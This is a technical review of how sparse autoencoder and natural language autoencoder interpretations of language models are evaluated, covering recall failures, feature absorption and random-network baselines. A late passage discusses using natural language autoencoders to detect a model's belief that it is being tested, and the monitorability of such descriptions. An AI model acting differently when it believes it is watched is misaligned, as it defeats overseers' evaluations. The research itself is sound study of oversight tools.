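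Drawing texts at random is a poor substitute because most latents rarely fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has less than a 10% chance of containing one firing, so the sample has to be stratified by activation.

A longer list of top examples helps only partly. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, groups them and can give the feature several descriptions. This can uncover a second meaning if that meaning also appears in the chosen corpus and in the top 1%.

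Another option is to generate texts that activate a direction, which avoids relying on a corpus for examples. But in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), descriptions written from generated texts covered only 38% of the held-out passages on which a feature fired, compared with 71% for descriptions written from corpus passages. The generated texts were less varied, so they showed a narrower range of what activates the feature.

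**Using several corpora, separately.** Pooling the corpora can hide the problem. In BERT, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped for only 38% of the comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, a pooled top ten would have included nothing from one of the two. (A list of the easternmost towns of France and Spain together would likewise be entirely French.)

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the BERT result by noting that its own top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. It also argues that neurons that predict a particular next token should be more consistent than BERT's. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting the illusion to be less of a problem, but text from two sources could still share the cue that the neuron responds to. The paper also concedes that the illusion could remain for neurons that activate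 most strongly in only one kind of text.

Almost any ten similar sentences suggest some description, so a researcher who doesn't write down a prediction before going to a second dataset will probably find another description there. Leavitt and Morcos's demand for falsifiable hypotheses applies here too. For neuron 221, one could predict that in both Wikipedia and novels, sentences about songs activate it more than other sentences do, then collect the sentences without looking at its activations. If the prediction fails, a narrower claim about Quora questions might still be true, but testing it would require new Quora questions.

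### Does the same happen with SAE latents?

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that evidence about SAE latents also depends on the dataset. It is less clear whether the latents' apparent meanings change as much as neuron 221's did.

In the closest comparison, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on four corpora: the Pile, web pages from C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. For each latent and corpus, they generated a description from the ten texts with the highest activations and computed auto-interpretability scores for that description.

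If scores reflected stable properties of the latents, a latent that scored well on one corpus would usually score well on the others. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. Depending on the scoring method, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 for Pythia and from 0.02 to 0.41 for Apertus. Most of this inconsistency was not visible in the average scores. On one common measure, for example, Pythia's average stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora.

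Some latents may be specific to one kind of text, but agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Scores were about as unstable when the researchers used only the Pile and drew a different ten texts from the top 100. For one latent, five draws gave nearly identical descriptions, yet the correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Much of the disagreement between corpora may therefore be noise in the scoring.

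The descriptions changed less. For Pythia, their average cosine similarity was 0.84 across corpora, compared with 0.89 across draws from the Pile. The difference is consistent with the corpus having a small effect on meaning, but it is hard to judge without knowing how similar the descriptions of unrelated latents are.

A vision model provides more direct evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a language model that can read images judged whether the labels of the most active latents matched each picture. The labels matched less often on pictures from outside the original distribution, especially in later layers. This is consistent with labels written for one dataset fitting another less well, but unfamiliar pictures may also contain things for which the SAE has no latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*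 (2026) notes that an SAE's training objective does not guarantee how its latents behave outside the training distribution.

A different problem arises when researchers use labelled data to choose a latent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the accompanying text. The best ones reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD, the dataset used to choose them. A few also did well on some other datasets, but performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was poor. They also found latents in an earlier layer that worked well for BoolQ, equations and questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them.

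## Wrong firings and misses among the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Heindrich and colleagues could test their latents on labelled datasets. Most concepts have no such dataset, so Templeton and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether the latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the right texts. That model, from March 2024, is long out of date, but their work remains a useful case because they tested precision carefully and recall hardly at all. Later researchers measured recall and found many misses.

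### Scoring the texts on which a feature fires

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Their main test covers four features, which they describe as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, they collected about 1,000 activations. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model from the same family, then compared the text around each activation with the feature's description and gave it a score:

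| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the text, or not to the part where the feature fired |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the words on which the feature fired, or related to nearby words |
| 3 | It clearly matches the words on which the feature fired |

Texts that strongly activated a feature all scored as highly consistent with its description, and scores fell as activations weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature fired weakly on assembly instructions specifying which through-holes to use for which parts.

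Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE may have separated two concepts imperfectly, other directions may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong. They are not very worried about weak activations, because strong ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable when explaining behaviour, but someone using the feature to search for a concept cannot simply ignore weak activations, since some may occur on real mentions of it.

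The 1,000 activations came from the data used to train the SAE, so the scores are weak evidence about robustness. Templeton and colleagues also chose the four features because their meanings were straightforward, which made the automatic scoring more reliable. They warn that these features are not representative. For a broader comparison, they compared random latents with random neurons, and the latents scored higher on average, both on this scale and in auto-interpretability tests. This comparison supports using SAEs over single neurons, but it does not provide a null baseline.

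Templeton and colleagues tested another feature, for errors in code, by trying to rule out narrower descriptions. It fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", so it might have been a feature for Python or for typing errors. But it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. A few well-chosen examples like these can rule out a wrong description that a thousand similar ones would not. They cannot show that the feature responds to every kind of error, and the researchers suspect that many other features help cover the full range.

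### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the transit feature to five times its maximum activation made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

These results add evidence about the features' effects on output, which the scores did not measure. The researchers wrote the descriptions by looking only at texts on which the features fired, then steered the model on prompts where the features were inactive, so the descriptions could have failed to predict the effect. But the experiment shows only that the direction is enough to make the model talk about the bridge when its activation is set to ten times the highest value recorded on ordinary text.

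Clamping the code feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. When the feature was clamped to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. These values are still extreme, but an effect that reverses with the sign is harder to explain as general disruption.

### Texts on which the features stayed silent

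Templeton and colleagues report only a basic check of recall. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and no other feature had a higher average activation on any of these sentences. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on English words. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence refers to the bridge about as clearly as any text could, so the check provides little evidence that the feature also fires on passing mentions.

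Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a larger test, which it presents as preliminary. For each of the four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated how relevant the concept was to each snippet, from 0 to 10. The ratings did not depend on the features' activations.

The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the sample to test. The other three features failed to fire on most snippets in which their concept was present, even when the rating was 9 or 10, although one active token anywhere in a snippet counted as a success. The brain sciences feature missed a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, the transit feature missed a discussion of tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

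Some other latents had higher recall. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet about attractions with a rating of at least 9. But high recall alone doesn't make a latent a better match, since a latent that fires on all text has perfect recall. For transit, the latent with the highest recall had no clear meaning.

Anthropic suggests that several latents may represent a concept together. For example, one latent fires close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature does not. If several latents do represent brain sciences together, calling one of them "the brain sciences feature" is misleading. But the researchers could not find groups that covered all the clear examples, and they acknowledge that the SAE may have failed to capture part of what the model knows.

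### Feature absorption

The way SAEs are trained causes some misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether latents track the first letter of a word, a concept with a definite right answer. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter from the activation. A second latent, which responds to forms of "short", fired instead.

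The sparsity penalty explains why. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary S word then has the activation **p**, and "short" has the activation **p** + **c**. With one latent for each direction, both must fire on "short", and the penalty from the SAE's loss is

$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can put both directions into the decoder of the "short" latent. That latent can now rebuild **p** + **c** alone. Its decoder direction has length √2, so the penalty is

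$$\lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$$

The reconstruction is equally good and the loss is lower. For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must stay silent on "short" but still fire on other S words. An encoder direction of **p** − **c** does exactly that:

$$(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{p} = 1 \qquad (\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

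Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It can occur whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". They reproduced it with artificial data built from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they appeared independently. But when the second appeared only with the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the second latent's decoder pointed along the sum of the two directions.

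To confirm that the same thing happens in Gemma, researchers examined how the "short" latent affects spelling. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to the activation. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating this latent hurt the correct answer far more than ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared if they first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The information that "short" starts with S had therefore moved into the "short" latent.

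To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first found the latent, or the small set of latents, that best identified each letter. A single latent is not always enough. In one SAE, for instance, separate latents responded to capital and lower-case L, which is harmless because both are easy to find. They then computed

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

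A word counted as a case of absorption only if none of the letter's latents fired and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents per token. The measured rates are probably too low, because they leave out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. They also cover only the first 17 or so layers, because by later layers the model has moved the letter information to another token, and ablation at the original word has little effect.

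Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect a concept. If a latent for deception failed to activate on one common form of deception, its top examples would not reveal the gap. Ablating the latent would also not remove the concept from the missed cases, since its activation there is already zero.

Changing the level of sparsity does not solve the problem. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. None of the SAEs matched the probe's average F1 score.

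### Recall across thousands of latents

First letters are unusually easy to label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for latents in general that needs neither labels nor written descriptions. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent.

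Among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average recall was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. Larger SAEs had lower recall in all seven designs tested, including one meant to avoid the problems of large SAEs.

Some latents with high auto-interpretability scores had low recall. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between auto-interpretability score and recall was 0.24.

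The language model might have written poor imitations, in which case the latents should not have activated. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people a latent's real examples next to another text, without saying where the text came from. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. So as far as human readers could tell, most of the misses were failures of the latents, not of the imitations.

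These averages look much better than the results for Claude 3 Sonnet's features, partly because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's researchers looked for texts that matched a written description, which may have been broader than what the latent represents. Tian and colleagues looked for texts that resembled the latent's examples, including its ten strongest. They also excluded rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the SAEs with a million latents and 51% in those with 65,000, so the averages describe the more common and simpler latents.

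A latent can also have high average recall despite absorption. For example, a "starts with S" latent could fire on all ten new texts because none contained "short", and still miss that word whenever it appears.

### Descriptions that are too broad

A miss can result from a flaw in the description as well as in the latent. A latent that fires only on tunnels will seem to have poor recall if someone describes it as "transit infrastructure". In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that when they included automatically written descriptions in their prompts, the new texts were less likely to activate the latents, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

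Auto-interpretability tests can fail to catch descriptions that are too broad. Suppose the test texts on which the tunnel latent does not fire are random web pages about recipes or football. A model given the description "transit infrastructure" will correctly predict no activation on them, and the description will score well. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for similar sentences on which the latent does not fire. A sentence about a railway station would expose the error, because the description wrongly predicts an activation. Templeton and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tried "rihgt" in an English sentence.

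Ma and colleagues found that existing methods tended to produce explanations that were too broad and ignored latents with more than one meaning. They improved the explanations by splitting each one into separate components and refining it over several rounds. The resulting explanations can be more accurate, but they cannot fix a latent that misses arbitrary cases. An accurate explanation of the latent in Chanin and colleagues' example would be "starts with S, except 'short'", perhaps with many more exceptions.

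### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method does without latents altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation vector **x** into a written description and another to turn the description back into a vector. If V is the first model and R the second, training minimises the average of

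$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x})) \rVert^2$$

As in an SAE, the aim is to reconstruct the activation, but the intermediate representation is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of latents. Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of text. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions can help researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

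The descriptions also contain false statements. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims substantial, and further training did not reduce it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important claims by other means.

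*Natural language autoencoders* are trained to produce descriptions from which a vector can be rebuilt. This training only weakly penalizes false details, because a description containing one may still rebuild nearly the same vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well reconstruction error separates true descriptions from false ones. The true description had the lower error in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When compared with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims had been made false, it had the lower error only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Substituting the description of another activation raised the error by about 24 degrees, while substituting one of the altered versions raised it by 0.06 degrees.

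One remedy is to reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this during a short final phase of training, using a language model to check each description against the original text, and the checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. Training against false details can thus bring back the overly broad descriptions that Ma and colleagues found for SAEs.

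This kind of checking works only for claims about the text, which anyone can read. The more interesting claims are about the model, for example that it believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe such a belief, so they tested whether mentions of it rose and fell as expected. Mentions were more common on test transcripts than on ordinary use. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. They also tended to become rarer when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

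*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation that merely registered an artificial prompt or a benchmark format would change in the same way. The objection is strongest for the rewritten prompts, because making a prompt more realistic also changes its format. One could separate the two by putting real user requests into a benchmark's format and test questions into the style of ordinary requests, then telling the model whether it was being tested. If the descriptions changed with the format regardless of what the model had been told, they would reflect the prompt's appearance rather than a belief about the prompt.

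## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks or with random parts

Templeton and colleagues' comparison of latents with neurons had no null baseline. Some later researchers built such baselines by training SAEs on networks with random weights, and others by training SAEs on ordinary networks while keeping part of the SAE at or near random values. In both cases, several standard scores hardly fell.

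### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-*k* SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream at many layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their weights or in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

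| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the input and output embeddings keep their trained values |
| Step 0 | All weights, at their values before training began |
| Noise control | The embeddings only: each occurrence of a token gets fresh noise |

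In the noise control, a word such as "tennis" has a different vector every time it appears. A latent has nothing consistent to respond to, so Heap and colleagues expected descriptions of these latents to be useless.

Heap and colleagues' main auto-interpretability score comes from a test called fuzzing. A language model first writes a description of a latent. It is then given other texts with some tokens marked by special characters and, using only the description, judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1. Heap and colleagues tested 100 latents from each SAE.

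For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. At the smallest model size, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. A second test, in which the model had to pick out whole texts that activate the latent, gave similar results.

The SAEs' reconstructions were also broadly similar. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, was closer between trained and random networks than between either and the noise control. The total activation of the latents was similar for trained and re-randomised networks but often different at step 0, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. Another common measure is how much of a model's ability to predict text remains when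 the reconstruction replaces the activation. It was not useful for this comparison because a random network cannot predict text.

Auto-interpretability scores can also fail to show that an SAE is poor. Heap and colleagues trained small SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only four latents active at a time. These SAEs had twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions, compared with 64 times as many for the standard SAEs. Their reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the standard SAEs, but their auto-interpretability scores were about the same.

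### Why token entropy separates the networks

The latents found in random networks respond mostly to single tokens. One latent from the step-0 version of the largest model fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, equipment for practising medical procedures, and Asics shoes. Another, from a re-randomised network, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting designer's company. It is easy to describe such latents and predict when they will fire, so they can score well without representing any concept.

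Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Let *p*ₜ be the share of the latent's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token *t*. The entropy of this distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The "trainers" latent has an entropy of 0 bits if it fires on that token alone. A latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

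The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was lower and did not rise in the same way. A trained network, unlike a random one, has learned to represent related words and phrases in similar ways, so a latent in a later layer can respond to a topic such as economic development however the text expresses it.

The noise control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions, so high entropy alone is not evidence of meaning. In random networks, latents that fired on more kinds of token were usually harder to describe. Only the trained networks had a group of latents with both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores, and this group is not visible in the average score.

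Low entropy does not show that a latent is an artefact. A latent that fired on "trainers" only when the word meant shoes would still have an entropy of 0, although the network would have to use the context to tell shoes from coaches. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is. Checking whether a single-token latent distinguishes the token's different meanings would be more informative.

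### How random weights preserve structure in text

Text is already sparse, because any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose that an activation **x** is the sum of a few directions out of a large set. If the columns of a matrix **D** are these directions and **z** is a list of their strengths, mostly zeros, then **x** = **Dz**. A random layer that multiplies **x** by a weight matrix **W** produces

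$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}) = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but **z** is the same sparse list. An SAE can still look for a short list of active directions, even though the layer has learned nothing.

Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data, and noise with the same mean and spread, through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs could encode the sparse inputs with much less latent activation than the noise inputs at the same reconstruction quality. For the network's outputs, this difference was small, and both sets of outputs were fairly sparse. Random layers may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

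In the noise control, descriptions of the latents were no better than chance, even though the noise passed through many layers with nonlinear functions. This suggests that sparse structure alone does not make latents easy to describe, and that they also need something consistent in the text to respond to, which ordinary embeddings provide. The comparison is imperfect because the layers in this control were trained rather than random.

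On this account, the activations of random networks do contain a direction for "trainers", and the SAEs correctly find it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the network has learned to compute something. SAEs may still find something extra in trained networks; Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not establish it.

### Recovering known features

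Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot check directly how many of them an SAE finds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data for which they had such a list. They drew 3,200 random directions **f**ᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

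Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if not, and *c*ᵢ is its strength, usually fairly close to 1. Each data point contained 20 features on average. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature appeared in about 6% of data points and the rarest in about three in a million, a long tail like the one researchers see in language models.

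The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, both matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

When the features occurred equally often, two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet explained 67% of the variance. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero. The plain TopK design succeeded on these data.

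Unequal feature frequencies made recovery harder for TopK and somewhat easier for the others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, BatchTopK 9% and JumpReLU 7%. BatchTopK and JumpReLU found almost only the most common features, but their reconstructions still explained 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality again didn't show that most features were missing.

Interference between features makes the task difficult. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude. If 20 features are present at strength 1, the reading along an absent feature's direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. Roughly 1 in 80 absent features will have a reading above 1, the strength of a feature that is present. Even someone who knows all the directions would therefore get about 40 false positives on each data point, compared with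 20 real features. But TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions can be learned despite this interference.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a more structured artificial dataset from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) in which features are correlated. They took each true feature's highest cosine with any latent and averaged the results. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explained nearly the same share of the variance, 90% and 89%, but the average cosine was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

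### SAEs with frozen parts

The second half of the study used real activations, from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that limited what the SAE could learn:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value. The encoder learns as usual.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder again learns as usual.
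- The **frozen encoder** keeps every encoder direction at its random starting value. The decoder and the thresholds learn.

They trained all of them on the same 500 million tokens. For Gemma, each SAE had 73,728 latents.

The sparse probing test uses labelled examples to choose the latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only that latent, and guessing gives 0.5. The RAVEL test measures whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, copying some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A learned mask selects which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts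 stay the same.

These are the scores of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 on auto-interpretability, and the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, although about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Descriptions of the baselines' latents included "words expressing kindness" and names of sports teams.

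Korznikov and colleagues rely on scores from different baselines when they summarise these results as showing that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse than the frozen decoder at probing.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder, which gives the most striking results, is not really random. If a direction of length one has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction **r**, it can be written as

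$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** has length one and is at right angles to **r**, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose **u** freely. The decoder direction can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed region around any of the random starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder therefore cannot match the feature closely, though it may still have learned something about it.

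They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the perpendicular part has a length of only 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With decoder directions completely frozen at the same kind of random vectors, it fell to 0.56. So letting the directions move slightly accounts for much of the editing score. It did not help with probing, where the completely frozen decoder scored 0.67, slightly better than the soft-frozen ones.

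The frozen-decoder SAE has a different weakness as a baseline for probing. Probing and auto-interpretability depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Because this SAE's encoder is trained, it could have learned to fire on real concepts. The frozen-encoder SAE is a better null baseline for claims about when latents fire, and the fully trained SAE clearly outperforms it on these measures at layer 12. The frozen encoder still captures some real information, because its inputs are activations from a trained network and some of its 73,728 random directions will track a given concept fairly well.

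An edit that changes nothing gets an editing score of 0.5, the average of 0 for never changing the intended fact and 1 for always preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than doing nothing. At the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. The baselines came close to them there only because the trained SAEs could hardly edit anything.

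Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with five frozen variants, in two designs and on three layers, with three seeds per condition. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The trained SAEs usually did better, but often by less than one might expect if their advantage came from finding the network's real features.

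### Weak metrics or failed SAEs?

These results could mean either that SAEs do not find real features or that the standard metrics are too lenient to detect whether they do.

There is strong evidence that the metrics are lenient. Auto-interpretability gives high scores to latents in networks that have learned nothing, and its scores did not reflect the poor reconstructions of very small SAEs. The version used by Korznikov and colleagues tests a description on texts that activate the latent and on random texts that do not. Ma and colleagues showed that overly broad descriptions can pass this kind of test. Explained variance can also be high when an SAE has recovered almost none of the known features.

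The evidence that SAEs fail on language models is less direct. Comparisons with frozen SAEs cannot show this alone, because a lenient metric would give similar scores even if the trained SAE had found every feature and the frozen one none. The synthetic test measures feature recovery, and three of the four designs did badly. But the outcome depends on the design, and nobody knows how closely the artificial data resemble a language model's activations.

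TopK's results show how easily the two readings are confused. On real activations, frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of the simplified synthetic data. That doesn't follow if, as they mainly conclude, the metrics used on real activations cannot measure recovery. TopK also had the best recovery on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated.

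*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* changed its conclusion between versions. The abstract of the first version, from February 2026, stated that SAEs recovered only 9% of true features and were failing at their core task, and concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports low recovery, of 7% to 9%, for three of four designs. It concludes that the metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". The scores for the frozen baselines are the same in both.

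The later conclusion is better supported. It is also a practical reason to train the three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design and compare them on each metric separately. The comparison is most useful when the metric depends on the frozen part.

### Networks in which training makes a clear difference

Heap and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This agrees with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small Pythia models, so a null baseline from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

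In a stricter test, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that process chess games (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, 2024). The SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, in which rare words often correspond to meaningful concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to one token.

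This difference is a good reason to prefer chess for testing SAEs. Whether a knight stands on a particular square depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent cannot represent it by responding to a single token. A comparable test in language would use concepts that depend on context, such as which of two people a pronoun refers to. These concepts would be chosen before looking at any latents.

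The evidence from vision is mixed. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a network that relates images to text, with untrained SAEs of the same shape. At two layers, some of the trained latents showed clearer concepts, but at two other layers many remained ambiguous. The researchers judged this from images, without scoring it.

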